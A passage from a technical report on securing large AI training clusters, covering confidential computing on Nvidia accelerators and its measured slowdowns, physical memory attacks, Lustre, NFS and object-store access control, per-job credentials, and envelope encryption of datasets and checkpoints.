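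Traffic to other servers is a much bigger problem. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks direct RDMA between the network card and the accelerator's memory, so the data has to pass through the processor at both ends, using the slow staging buffers. In the reference cluster's gradient exchange, each accelerator sends 31 GB. At 10 GB per second, this would take 3.1 seconds instead of 0.62. If none of the extra time overlapped with computation, a 10-second step would take about 12.5 seconds, or about 18 seconds at 3.5 GB per second. These estimates are rough, since Asad and Grunseid didn't test training across servers, but they suggest that this limitation could matter more than any other in a large cluster.

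The newer method removes the staging buffer and lets the accelerator access the confidential virtual machine's memory directly. It does this by combining two standards. TDISP lets the virtual machine accept a device as part of its protected environment, and IDE encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. The processor and accelerator must both support the method, and any PCIe switch between them must be compatible.

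If the network card supports TDISP too, direct RDMA could work again inside the protected environment. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described direct access as a future option for Blackwell, and it was still unavailable on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026. Buyers should ask for a demonstration with the exact processor, network card and driver they plan to use.

### What each generation encrypts

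All recent Nvidia generations with confidential computing encrypt traffic between the processor and the accelerator. They differ in how they treat NVLink.

| Hardware | NVLink traffic in confidential mode | Largest protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper servers, such as those with H100s | Unencrypted | 8 accelerators |
| Blackwell servers (HGX B200 and B300) | Encrypted | 8 accelerators |
| Blackwell racks (GB200 and GB300 NVL72) | Apparently no rack-wide protection | No rack-wide group |
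| Vera Rubin racks (NVL72) | Encrypted | 72 accelerators and 36 processors |

Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper for performance reasons, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would require about 3% of the chip's computing power, energy or board space. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate and doesn't include any delay to training.

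The entry for Blackwell racks is an inference. StorageReview calls Vera Rubin NVL72 the first rack-scale platform with Nvidia's confidential computing across the whole system, which implies that earlier racks lacked it. An operator with GB200 racks should get written confirmation from Nvidia before assuming that their NVLink cables carry encrypted data.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin system is the most important change for large clusters. When Nvidia presented it in January 2026, VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every bus in the rack, including the NVLink fabric. The system has since gone into production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and Lambda among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the same speed with encryption as without, but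 provides no training measurements.

Nvidia also offers a version without virtual machines. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), the company launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October for developers of frontier models who rent dedicated servers. The developer controls and verifies the server, and the provider stays outside the trusted environment. This suits a large training run better than sharing a server would. Nvidia's overview doesn't cover whether network cards can access accelerator memory directly in this mode, so a buyer with thousands of servers should ask about that first.

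Encrypting every link still leaves some information exposed. The accelerator has to decrypt data to compute with it, and Nvidia's design relies on the chip package to protect that data. Encryption also doesn't hide when a link is busy. *NVBleed* (2025) showed that activity on a shared NVLink can leak information between virtual machines. In one test, the leak was enough to identify which 3D character another user was displaying. The experiments used the first two generations of NVLink, so they are weak evidence about current racks, but they are another reason to give each tenant whole servers.

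A protection available on one maker's chips may be missing from another's, so a developer who trains on several kinds of chip needs to check each one. Jang notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs, for example, did not yet support confidential computing on the accelerator.

### Measured training slowdowns

The best available training measurements come from Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. They trained their own models on one server with eight B200s and an Intel Xeon 6767P, both with and without confidential computing. Lee, Wang and colleagues earlier studied smaller models in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), but they had to imitate the encryption in software because Nvidia hadn't released the necessary drivers.

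| Test | Model | Batch size | Hardware | Effect on step time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | Not reported | Eight B200s | 13.95 to 15.8 seconds (13% longer) |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | Not reported | Eight B200s | 14.5 to 18.0 seconds (24% longer) |
| Asad and Grunseid | Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | Not reported | Eight B200s | 2.16 to 2.40 seconds (11% longer) |
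| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 1 per accelerator | Four accelerators, software encryption | 41.6 times as long |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 XL with larger transfers | 1 per accelerator | Four accelerators, software encryption | About 3 times as long |

A 13% slowdown would add almost 12 days to a 90-day run. The estimated slowdown from encrypting the training fabric is far smaller, at 0.4%, if the network cards can keep up.

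Asad and Grunseid attribute the training slowdown entirely to encrypted communication between accelerators. In their tests on four B200s, encryption reduced the speed of an all-reduce from 185 to 156 GB per second. They call this a 10% loss, but the figures work out to 16%. Small transfers slowed more. The delay for a short write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

The lost bandwidth can't fully explain the 8-bit job's 24% slowdown. Communication takes 19% longer at 156 GB per second than at 185, so even a step consisting only of communication would grow by just 19%. Delays to small transfers or to the start of each piece of work probably account for some of the slowdown. The 8-bit steps were slightly longer than the 16-bit ones even without encryption, which doesn't fit well with Asad and Grunseid's suggestion that 8-bit training slows more because its steps are shorter and communication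 takes up a larger share of the time.

Lee and colleagues' results are much worse because the encryption ran on the accelerators, where it competed with training. Their software also sent the gradients in many small pieces. They count 4(n−1) encryption and decryption operations for an all-reduce among n accelerators. One training step of GPT-2 XL contained 142 all-reduces, which makes 1,704 operations per step with four accelerators. Combining the gradients into pieces of about 430 MB instead of 44 MB cut the running time by a factor of seven. The extreme slowdowns no longer apply to hardware that encrypts NVLink itself, but sending fewer, larger messages should still help.

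All of these tests used at most eight accelerators. They don't include the blocked RDMA transfers between servers, so 11–13% is probably too optimistic for a confidential training run across many Blackwell servers.

### Why inference slows down for different reasons

Inference, in which a finished model answers requests, usually loses less speed. When Nvidia tested the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on an HGX B300 server with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 1.0–7.5%. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but throughput fell by 2% or less in only two of its 14 test settings. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 3% for the 229-billion-parameter MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, with 32 simultaneous requests and fairly long answers. With short answers, the loss rose to 14%.

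On a single accelerator, the slowdown comes mainly from communication with the processor. The processor launches each piece of work by sending the accelerator a command, and encryption increased the time per launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. One model needed about 185 launches for each round of tokens, so encryption added 2.3 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5. Bundling the launches removes most of this delay, and in a synthetic test it reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

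Copying results back to the processor can also delay the accelerator. The accelerator normally starts the next round of work during the copy, but in confidential mode the software had to wait for the copy to finish. This cut the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter model by 34–39%. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, tests on another model showed almost no loss at typical settings.

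These delays matter less within a training step, which lasts seconds rather than milliseconds. Even 10,000 launches at an extra 12 microseconds each would add only 0.12 seconds, less than 1% of the 14-second steps in the training test. The path through the processor matters again when training has to move large amounts of data over it, as it does when gradients can't go directly to the network card, and an inference benchmark on one server doesn't measure that effect.

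### Physical attacks on protected memory

Confidential computing is weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory to observe the encrypted data, and recovered secret keys, including attestation keys, from patterns in it. They also showed that the attack could undermine the attestation of Nvidia's accelerators. A group from Belgium and Britain had recently shown a related attack on older memory with a device costing about $50.

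Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to stop attacks of this kind. Nertney and Mandakolathur likewise exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", but they list protection against devices inserted on memory connections as one of Nvidia's goals. The published attacks show that operators shouldn't rely on that protection for the processor's memory.

The attacks require physical access, so confidential computing is still useful against a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator who can't enter the machine room. They are more serious for a company that rents servers from a provider it doesn't trust, because the provider's staff can open the servers. A stolen attestation key could also make a machine elsewhere appear genuine. The verifier should therefore accept a report only if it has a valid signature and comes from a chip that the operator has recorded as being in a known,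 guarded building.

### The SL5 requirement and current products

The SL5 standard requires accelerators in a weight enclave to encrypt everything they send to one another over links such as NVLink. Thiergart and colleagues also require each accelerator to block the host's access to its memory before decrypting incoming data, and to finish encrypting outgoing data before restoring that access. Even someone with full control of the server must not be able to override this.

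Thiergart and colleagues found that current products fall short of SL5. Blackwell relies on the main processor's protected environment to isolate memory and verify code, whereas under SL5 the accelerator should control both. A flaw in the processor could therefore expose the accelerator too. Commercial products also exclude physical attacks from their threat models, while SL5 requires tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted.

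A third gap is that a compromised host could leak data by running individually harmless programs in a particular order. The standard suggests that firmware enforce an approved sequence, or that the steps be combined into larger programs that the operator has checked in advance. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, as evidence that an accelerator can protect its memory and check the order of its work without trusting the main processor.

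Vera Rubin appears to meet the requirement for encrypted links within a rack, but Nvidia's description still includes the processors in the protected environment. The other gaps will take longer to close because chip makers have to design the missing features into the silicon. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to negotiate for these features years before purchase, then test a sample of the delivered accelerators. The tests should include attempts to read protected memory from the host and to load unsigned firmware.

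## Controlling access to shared storage

Encryption can protect a checkpoint on its way to storage, but once it arrives, the storage system's access rules determine who can read, replace or delete it. Thousands of servers share the same storage, so a weak rule can let an intruder on one server copy every project's files.

### Local drives, parallel file systems and object stores

Reading a file from a server's local drive doesn't use the network. The data travels over PCIe to main memory and then to the accelerator. The file may be lost if the server fails, so local drives mainly hold temporary copies. Juniper's *Storage Backend Fabric* suggests that local drives may be enough for a small cluster, but that a large one needs external storage for datasets and checkpoints.

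A parallel file system spreads files over many storage servers so that thousands of machines can read and write at once. In Lustre, an open-source system that many supercomputers use, a training server (the client) first sends a metadata server a request to open the file. The metadata server checks the permissions and returns the locations of the file's pieces. The client then fetches the pieces directly from the storage servers, often by RDMA. Zhu and colleagues report that 3FS, DeepSeek's parallel file system, reads 6.6 tebibytes per second from 180 storage servers. At that speed, reading the reference cluster's 14 TB checkpoint would take about two seconds.

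An object store keeps each file as an object in a container called a bucket. The client sends a signed web request with the object's name. A gateway checks the signature and permissions, then returns the data, usually over TCP. This is slower for small reads, so operators often copy what a job needs to faster storage.

### A separate storage network or a shared one

Juniper's design gives storage its own switches and each server a dedicated storage network card. A server with eight H100s has a single 100 Gb/s storage link, because storage traffic is much lighter than training traffic. In the other common layout, which Netris describes, storage traffic shares the front-end network.

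A shared network is often fast enough for storage traffic. Dauchy and Degremont (2024), in *AI Workload Optimization with Lustre*, found that language-model jobs read very little while computing, but that checkpoints can cause large peaks in writing. In the reference cluster, writing a checkpoint at 2 TB per second uses only about 8 Gb/s of each server's bandwidth. The combined 16 Tb/s puts more strain on the core switches and could delay logins and logs for several seconds.

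Restarts can cause a larger peak. If all 128 copies of the model read the full checkpoint, the storage system has to deliver 1.8 petabytes (PB), which takes 15 minutes at 2 TB per second. It is much faster for one copy to read the checkpoint and pass it to the others over the training fabric.

A separate storage network is safer against mistakes in front-end rules, because internet-facing machines have no direct connection to it. It does little against an intruder on a training server, because the server needs a storage connection in either layout. The shared layout has one security advantage in clusters where DPUs already control front-end traffic, because the same DPUs can also restrict access to storage.

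Tenants can share storage servers without being able to reach each other. The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026) describes storage servers that have a separate address on each tenant's VLAN. The tenants' networks stay separate as long as the servers, which are connected to all of them, do not forward traffic between them.

### Why root on one server can read everyone's files

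*Cross-Realm Lustre Kerberos on Large GPU clusters* (Degremont, 2023) states that Lustre "trusts root anywhere on the network". Lustre records each file's owner as a user number. By default, the client's operating system puts the user's number in each request, and the metadata server compares it with the file's permissions without requiring the client to prove that the number is correct. Root can run a program as any user without a password, so root on one training server can read and delete everyone's files.

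An attacker may not need an existing training server. Guo and colleagues warn that any rogue machine that can mount a typical supercomputer file system (connect to it as a client) has complete control of the data. According to *Lustre Kerberos Update* (Buisson, 2023), the machine needs only a network connection and the names of the file system and its management server. It can also join as a storage server, and Lustre might then give it pieces of new files to store.

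This is a serious problem when tenants have root on the servers they rent. Lustre has several remedies, which operators can combine:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What root on a training server can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Root squash | Acting as root on the file system | Pose as any ordinary user |
| Node map | Reaching other tenants' directories | Pose as anyone in the same tenant, or use another tenant's address if the network allows it |
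| Shared key | Connecting without the tenant's key | Copy the key and pose as anyone in the same tenant |
| Kerberos | Posing as a user without that user's ticket | Use the tickets of anyone active on that server |

### Root squash and node maps

With root squash, the file system treats root on a client as an unprivileged user, usually called "nobody". This protects system files and prevents some accidents. The Lustre manual cautions that it doesn't stop users from accessing one another's files, since someone with root on a client can first switch to another user's account. AWS's *Lustre root squash* presents it as an extra layer on top of network controls and file permissions.

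A node map is a set of rules for a group of clients. When a client connects, Lustre uses its network address to find the tenant's node map, then shows the client one subdirectory as if it were the whole file system. Lustre can also add a fixed amount to every user ID. In The Lustre Collective's example, a tenant's user IDs 0 to 99,999 become 100,000 to 199,999, so the tenant's root (user 0) becomes user 100,000. The storage side makes these changes, and root on the client can't undo them.

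In December 2023, Lustre's developers fixed a vulnerability that let users open files they had no permission to read. The flaw did not expose files outside the client's subdirectory (daniel, 2024, *CVE-2023-51786*), which suggests that the subdirectory boundary can hold when ordinary permissions fail.

Node maps depend on correct addresses and settings. In the Lustre Collective's example, one of the commands for the first tenant mistakenly names the second, so the rule that denies access to unknown users would apply to the wrong tenant. Operators should test every new node map by trying to open another tenant's files. Changes normally take about ten seconds to reach all the storage machines, and until then requests may follow either the old or the new rules, so operators should also wait before handing over a server.

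*Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef and Buisson, 2025) describes additions in Lustre 2.17 that let a node map give access to one main subdirectory and up to 255 others, each either read-only or writable. A scheduler can also create a temporary node map for one job, which inherits the tenant's restrictions and can add more. These temporary maps exist only in memory and disappear when a storage machine restarts or an administrator changes the permanent maps. The job would then presumably fall back to the tenant's wider permissions, so the scheduler has to detect the loss and recreate the map.

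### Shared keys and Kerberos

A shared key makes it harder for a client to gain access by using another tenant's address. Buisson (2025), in *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*, explains that the storage server uses the client's address to find the node map, then uses that map's key to verify the client. A client with a false address fails the check because it has the wrong key. The key identifies machines, so it doesn't separate users within a tenant.

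Removing a key from the storage servers blocks new connections but doesn't end existing ones. The Lustre manual says connections last seven days by default and suggests limiting them to one hour where practical. To cut off access sooner, Lustre 2.17 can ban a client by address and refuse its requests even if it is already connected.

Lustre's developers are also working on identifying tenants by key alone, without a list of addresses. This would let containers from several tenants share a server, whereas a client can currently belong to only one tenant. But a stolen key would work from any machine that can reach the storage servers and isn't on the ban list. For tenants who rent whole servers, it is safer to keep checking the address too.

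Kerberos identifies users as well as machines. A central server issues encrypted tickets, and a user must present one to access the file system. Root on a training server can no longer read someone's files just by using their user ID, but it can copy the tickets of users whose jobs run there. A long training job also needs a stored credential to renew its tickets, and root can copy that too. Kerberos therefore works best when each training server runs one job at a time and each job has its own account.

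Administrators can save effort by installing the same machine credential on every client, but the Lustre manual warns that one compromised client then makes them all insecure. Kerberos also causes operational problems. Diprose (2022) found in *Kerberos Integration with Lustre* that keys from old login sessions piled up and counted against each user's quota. Degremont's team saw unusually large tickets crash Lustre and had to allow at least 500 seconds for clients to reconnect after some storage failures. If training waited 500 seconds, the reference cluster would lose about 2,276 accelerator-hours each time.

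A newer proposal comes closer to giving each job its own file-system identity. Wang (2026), in *Managed Lustre*, describes a client that presents an identity token once, when it connects. Lustre ties the connection to one project number and refuses access to files with any other number, even for requests from root. Later requests are unsigned, which keeps them fast, but the network has to prevent anyone else from inserting requests into the connection. Wang expects the feature in Lustre 2.18.

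### How NFS differs

The Network File System (NFS), which many clusters use for home directories and code, has the same weakness in its basic form. Oracle's *Using Kerberos Authentication* notes that version 3 relies on the client to report the user's identity truthfully. Microsoft lists four options for version 4.1: ordinary user numbers, Kerberos, Kerberos with checks for altered data, and Kerberos with encryption.

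NFS is weaker than Lustre's node maps at confining a client to a subdirectory. Even when an administrator shares only one directory, Linux's usual settings may let a client reach other files on the same underlying file system by guessing their internal identifiers. NVD's *CVE-2025-12801* describes a separate flaw that let a version 3 client access any subdirectory of a shared directory, regardless of file permissions and root squash. Operators who use NFS for several tenants should give each tenant its own underlying file system.

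### Job credentials for object stores

Object stores avoid the problem of false user numbers because each request needs a valid signature. The risk is that someone copies the secret key that produces it. A permanent key in a configuration file could work for years after the job ends, so operators should use temporary keys that belong to one job:

1. The scheduler gives the job a signed token that names the job and its project.
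2. The job sends the token to a credential service, which checks the signature and confirms that the job is running.
3. The service returns a key that expires after, say, an hour and grants only that job's permissions.
4. The job signs its requests with the key, and the object store checks the signature, expiry time and permissions each time.
5. The job gets a new key before the old one expires. Once the job ends, the service refuses to issue any more.

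If each of the reference cluster's 2,048 servers renews its key hourly, the service receives only about one request every two seconds. An outage is a bigger concern than this load, because servers with expired keys can't save checkpoints. Renewing each key after half an hour leaves at least 30 minutes to repair the service.

A policy defines which identity may perform which action on which objects. It can apply to a whole bucket or only to objects whose names start with a given prefix. For example, a job might have permission to read only objects with the prefix "video/licensed/". Prefixes are easy to get wrong, since "runs/job-7" also matches "runs/job-70", while "runs/job-7/" doesn't. Permission to list names is usually separate and needs the same restriction. Datasets and checkpoints should be in different buckets, so that a mistake in one bucket's settings doesn't expose both.

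### Permissions for one training job

A training job needs to read its dataset and save checkpoints, but has no need to change the dataset or delete anything. The following design uses four identities:

| Identity | What it may do | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Read the dataset and create new checkpoint objects for this run | Training servers |
| Restore | Read one chosen checkpoint | Training servers, for a few minutes after a restart |
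| Clean-up | Delete this run's old checkpoints, without reading them | A management server |
| Export | Read approved checkpoints and copy them to a holding area for export | A separate host that runs no training jobs |

The training identity can't read checkpoints, even its own, so a restart needs the restore identity. The scheduler issues the restore key only for a restart, and the key expires as soon as the model has loaded. The cluster also needs the clean-up identity because the reference cluster saves 14 TB every six and a half minutes, or about 3.1 PB a day, which would otherwise fill its storage quickly.

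A checkpoint can be lost even if no one has permission to delete it, because in many object stores, writing to an existing name replaces the old object. The policy should accept a write only if the name is new, which Amazon's S3 and some other stores can enforce. Alternatively, the store can keep old versions for a fixed time. If the training software uses multi-part uploads, it may need permission to cancel an unfinished upload, but this should not let it delete a finished one.

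These rules are harder to reproduce in a parallel file system. Lustre can make the dataset's subdirectory read-only, and operators should check that the storage side rejects writes even from a client with root access. But a user who can create files in a directory can normally delete them too. One solution is for a program on a separate server to copy finished checkpoints to a directory that the training servers can't reach.

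Snapshots, read-only records of the file system at a particular moment, also protect against deletion. Lustre supports them if all its storage uses the ZFS file system. Taking a consistent snapshot blocks changes such as creating files, for up to 30 seconds by default, so it should not coincide with a checkpoint.

### A stolen credential and a rooted server

Suppose an attacker copies the training identity's key, or gains root on one of the job's servers. With the object-store design, the attacker could do the following:

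| Attempt | With the stolen key | With root on a training server |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the dataset | Yes, until the key expires | Yes, while the server remains in the job |
| Read saved checkpoints | No | Only during a restore |
| Delete or replace checkpoints | No | No |
| Upload a false checkpoint | Yes | Yes |
| Read other jobs' files | No | No, unless the server also has their keys |
| Use the export identity | No | No |

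In an hour at 100 Gb/s, an attacker with the job's key could copy 45 TB of text, almost as much as the 50 TB or so that a 90-day run uses with a 64 MB batch every 10 seconds. The job reads only 6.4 MB per second, so limiting its dataset reads to 100 MB per second would leave plenty of room and reduce what an attacker could copy in an hour to 0.36 TB. Video training would need a higher limit. The policy should also allow the key to be used only from the job's own network addresses, so that a copy is useless elsewhere.

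Either attacker could upload a false checkpoint and wait for the job to load it after a failure. The restore process needs to verify where a checkpoint came from, for example by checking a signature from a machine the attacker doesn't control. A storage quota prevents the attacker from filling the bucket.

Someone with root on a training server can read model weights without going through shared storage. Each server holds a sixteenth of the model, or 125 GB of weights, in its accelerators, and someone with root may be able to request the rest from other workers over the training fabric. Storage permissions can't prevent this, but they do protect other jobs' data and earlier checkpoints, which the operator can use for recovery.

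The same attacker would do more damage on Lustre. Without a node map, root could read and delete every project's files. A node map for the job would limit the attacker to the job's own directories, but they could still delete any checkpoint not yet copied elsewhere. After discovering the intrusion, the operator should ban the server's address, stop issuing keys to the job and restart it on clean machines.

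### Direct transfers to accelerators

Data from storage normally passes through the server's main memory before it reaches the accelerator. Direct transfers skip this step. In the design Zhu and colleagues outline, the storage server uses RDMA to write the data straight into a registered buffer in the accelerator's memory.

Transferring data directly between storage and an accelerator's memory saves memory bandwidth and work for the main processor, but it gives the storage server access to part of that memory. A compromised storage server could change the buffer after the accelerator had checked it. The job should therefore cancel the buffer's remote key before it checks and uses the data. Any check that used to run on the main processor also has to move to the accelerator or a DPU.

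Zhu and colleagues didn't build or measure this path. Its benefit for text training is probably small, because the whole cluster reads only 64 MB per step. The path may be more useful for video training or for loading checkpoints.

### Moving the storage client to a DPU

A DPU can keep storage credentials away from root on the server. The storage client runs on the DPU's own processors, and the server has to request files through it. Root can still request anything the job may read, but can't claim another user's identity or copy the credentials, provided the server can't administer the DPU.

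Zhu and colleagues moved the client for DAOS, an open-source object store for supercomputers, to an Nvidia BlueField-3 data processing unit (DPU) without changing the storage server's software. One channel handles logins, permissions and file names, and a faster one carries the data. They compared the DPU with an ordinary server with two 24-core AMD processors, using the same storage and a 100 Gb/s switch.

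| Test | Ordinary server | DPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MiB blocks over RDMA, one drive | About 6.4 GiB/s | About 6.4 GiB/s |
| 1 MiB blocks over RDMA, four drives | About 10–11 GiB/s | About 10–11 GiB/s |
| 4 KiB blocks over RDMA | Baseline | 20–40% fewer operations |
| 1 MiB reads over TCP, one drive | About 5–6 GiB/s | About 1.6–3.1 GiB/s |
| 4 KiB blocks over TCP | About 400,000–600,000 operations per second | About 180,000–230,000 |

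Large transfers over RDMA are the most relevant result for checkpoints. At 10 GiB/s, a server in the reference cluster could send its 6.8 GB share of a checkpoint in about 0.6 seconds, much faster than the storage system could accept it from all 2,048 servers at once. Datasets made of many small files would lose more performance, so it makes sense to pack the files into larger ones. TCP performance is too poor to use the DPU for many ordinary object-store connections, at least with this software.

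The comparison leaves out an important step, moving data from the DPU's memory to the server or an accelerator, because the benchmark program ran on the DPU itself. The 100 Gb/s switch also limited the fastest tests, so they don't show how the DPU would perform at 400 Gb/s. Zhu and colleagues list separate queues and speed limits for each tenant among the benefits, but didn't test either against an attacker.

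### The cost of authentication and metadata checks

Authenticating a client slows Lustre much less than protecting all the data it sends. Buisson (2015), in *Lustre & Kerberos*, measured each level of protection on a small test system. Degremont later tested authentication with a single client on an Nvidia cluster with H100 accelerators. Mark, a Lustre user, separately measured encryption with shared keys on virtual machines in Amazon's cloud.

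| Test | Protection | Loss of speed for large transfers | Loss of speed for metadata operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buisson | Kerberos authentication | Little or none | 5–10% |
| Buisson | Checks for altered data | 50% for writes, 60% for reads | 25% |
| Buisson | AES encryption | 75% for writes, 80% for reads | 40% |
| Degremont | Kerberos authentication | None | 5% on average, 23% for reading directory attributes |
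| Mark | Shared-key encryption | 53% for writes, 81% for reads | Not reported |

The encryption results come from old or modest hardware and probably overstate the loss on a new system, but they still explain why Degremont's team used only authentication. If checks for altered data halved the reference cluster's write speed, its loss from checkpoints and repeated work would rise from 3.6% to 5.1%, unless the writing happened in the background. Operators can also mix levels, as Diprose describes, by authenticating every connection but encrypting only those to the metadata servers, which handle far less data.

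Slower metadata operations hardly affect checkpoints. If each of the 16,384 accelerators creates one file and Lustre can create 100,000 files per second, a 10% loss of speed adds less than 0.02 seconds. Datasets with millions of small files are more sensitive. Reading the attributes of 10 million files at 100,000 per second takes 100 seconds, and Degremont's 23% loss would raise this to 130 seconds. A training job can avoid most of the delay by keeping a list of its files instead of scanning the directories at every start.

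These tests don't cover thousands of clients connecting at once. Degremont's file system had 24 metadata targets and 96 storage targets. Each target is a separate volume that every client connects to, so 2,048 clients need about 246,000 authenticated connections. If Lustre could set up 10,000 per second, this would take about 25 seconds. Keeping the file system mounted between jobs avoids this delay at most restarts. Hourly renewal adds an average of about 68 new connections per second, but sessions that started together would all renew at once, so operators should spread out the expiry times.

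## Encrypting and verifying datasets and checkpoints

Access rules protect stored files only while the storage system enforces them. A technician who removes a drive can read it on another machine, and an administrator of a storage server can copy its contents without going through the file system. Encryption keeps both from reading the data unless they also get the key. It doesn't show whether the data was correct before it was encrypted, and some forms don't reveal later changes, so datasets and checkpoints also need integrity checks.

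### Who can still read the data

Operators can encrypt stored data in the drive, on the storage server or on the training server. Encrypting it closer to the accelerators reduces the number of people and machines that can read it.

| Where encryption happens | Whom it stops | Who can still read the data |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Someone who steals or buys the drive | Storage administrators, anyone who intercepts unencrypted storage traffic, and root on a training server with access to the file |
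| Storage server | The same people, even if the drive's own encryption has a flaw | The same people as with drive encryption |
| Training server | Storage administrators and anyone on the storage network as well | Root on a training server that has the key, and anyone who controls the key service |

A self-encrypting drive encrypts data with its own circuits and loses almost no speed. Once unlocked, it decrypts data for any request from its server, so it mainly protects data on drives that leave the building for repair or disposal. Encryption on the storage server has a similar limit. Stefan's *Encryption per user Howto* advises users who don't trust the operators of a cluster running Ceph, an open-source storage system, to encrypt data on their own machines with keys they manage.

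Lustre can encrypt data on the training server. Whamcloud's *Lustre Client Encryption* (2024) explains that this protects it on the network and on the drives, but that the server's file cache always contains readable data. The University of Tübingen warns its cluster's users that once someone unlocks an encrypted folder, only ordinary file permissions protect it from other users.

The public draft of SP 800-234 (Guo et al.) lets operators choose different protection for different storage systems, depending on risk and the effect on speed. A reasonable choice is to use drive encryption everywhere and add encryption on the training server for checkpoints and confidential datasets.

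### A data key for every shard

Envelope encryption uses two kinds of key. A data key encrypts one checkpoint or one shard, the piece of a checkpoint that one accelerator saves. A master key encrypts, or wraps, the data keys. The master key stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally without revealing them. This is more complex than encrypting all checkpoints with one key, but a leaked data key exposes only the checkpoint or shard it encrypts.

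For a training job, the process could work like this:

1. At each save, the job generates a random data key for every shard and encrypts the shard with it.
2. The job wraps the data keys and stores them next to the shards.
3. After a failure, the restarted job sends the wrapped keys to a key service, along with an attestation report on the software its servers have loaded.
4. The service checks the report against its rules, and the HSM unwraps the keys.
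5. The service encrypts the keys so that only the attested job can read them, and sends them back.

The master key can be a pair, with a public key for wrapping and a private key for unwrapping. The training servers then need only the public key to save checkpoints. An intruder with root on one of these servers could still read the weights in its memory but couldn't decrypt earlier checkpoints.

With one shard per accelerator, a checkpoint in the reference cluster has 16,384 data keys. If the HSM unwrapped 1,000 keys per second, each restart would take 16 seconds longer. Operators can avoid this delay by adding a checkpoint key between the two levels. The HSM then unwraps only the checkpoint key, and the training servers use it to unwrap the data keys.

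Fresh data keys also protect against nonce reuse in AES-GCM, which needs a different number, called a nonce, for every message encrypted under the same key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that attackers may be able to infer the secret key if a nonce repeats even once. In practice, they can usually compare the two messages and forge authentication tags. A job that returns to an old checkpoint might also restore an old nonce counter and repeat its values, but this is harmless if each shard has a new random key.

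*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies envelope encryption to finished model files. Each tensor (a block of weights) has its own data key. The file's header remains readable, so a program can find and decrypt only the tensors it needs. A signature protects the header from changes. The header also contains rules for releasing the master key, some checked by the program that loads the model and others by a remote key service. The remote rules are stronger because someone who controls the loading program can remove its checks.

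### Replacing and destroying keys

Envelope encryption makes it easy to replace the master key, because the HSM only has to unwrap and rewrap each checkpoint key. For 1,000 stored checkpoints, this takes seconds. Re-encrypting the checkpoints themselves would mean reading and writing 14 PB, which takes almost four hours at 2 TB per second. If a data key has leaked, however, the operator has to re-encrypt the affected data, and any copy already stolen stays readable.

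Destroying a checkpoint's encryption key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten ones, which is useful in a cluster that writes 3.1 PB of checkpoints a day. This works only if no copy of the key remains in a backup, a log or a server's memory. If the wrapped key is stored in the checkpoint file, every copy of the file includes it. The operator would then have to destroy the master key, which would also make every other checkpoint that depends on it unreadable. To allow checkpoints to be deleted individually, the key service should keep each checkpoint key itself and store no wrapped copy with the files.

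An attacker can also delete keys to sabotage a training run. The University of Tübingen's guide warns that removing an encryption policy makes all the files under it inaccessible, and recommends backing up the policies. Losing every checkpoint at the end of a 90-day run would waste about 35 million accelerator-hours. Key deletion should therefore require two people and a waiting period of several days.

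### When the key service fails

A job can keep training and saving checkpoints without the key service if it generates its own data keys and wraps them with a public key. The job needs the service only to restart. With a failure every three hours on average, the chance of needing a restart during a one-hour outage is about 28%. A cluster of 16,384 accelerators that waited half an hour to restart would lose 8,192 accelerator-hours.

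A standby HSM in another part of the building is the best protection. The job can also keep the key to its latest checkpoint in the memory of several servers, so that if some fail, the others can restore the checkpoint without the key service. An intruder on one of those servers could then decrypt that checkpoint, but would probably gain little, since the server already holds part of the current model.

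A design that requests a new key from the service for every checkpoint is much more fragile. The reference cluster saves every six and a half minutes, so even a short outage of the service would leave it unable to save its progress securely.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE published a proposed standard for releasing the keys that decrypt model weights. Its Weight Custody Manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the conditions for decrypting them, including which software may run them. The model's builder and the key's custodian both sign the conditions. OPAQUE designed the manifest for customers who run a confidential model on their own infrastructure, but the same approach could control access to checkpoints.

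*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a server obtains a model key. The server asks a key broker for a random, single-use challenge, then returns an attestation report containing the challenge, a measurement (hash) of its software and a temporary public key. The broker checks the report's signatures, age and revocation status, then encrypts the model key with the temporary public key. Someone who intercepts the report and forwards it as their own gets a model key they can't decrypt.

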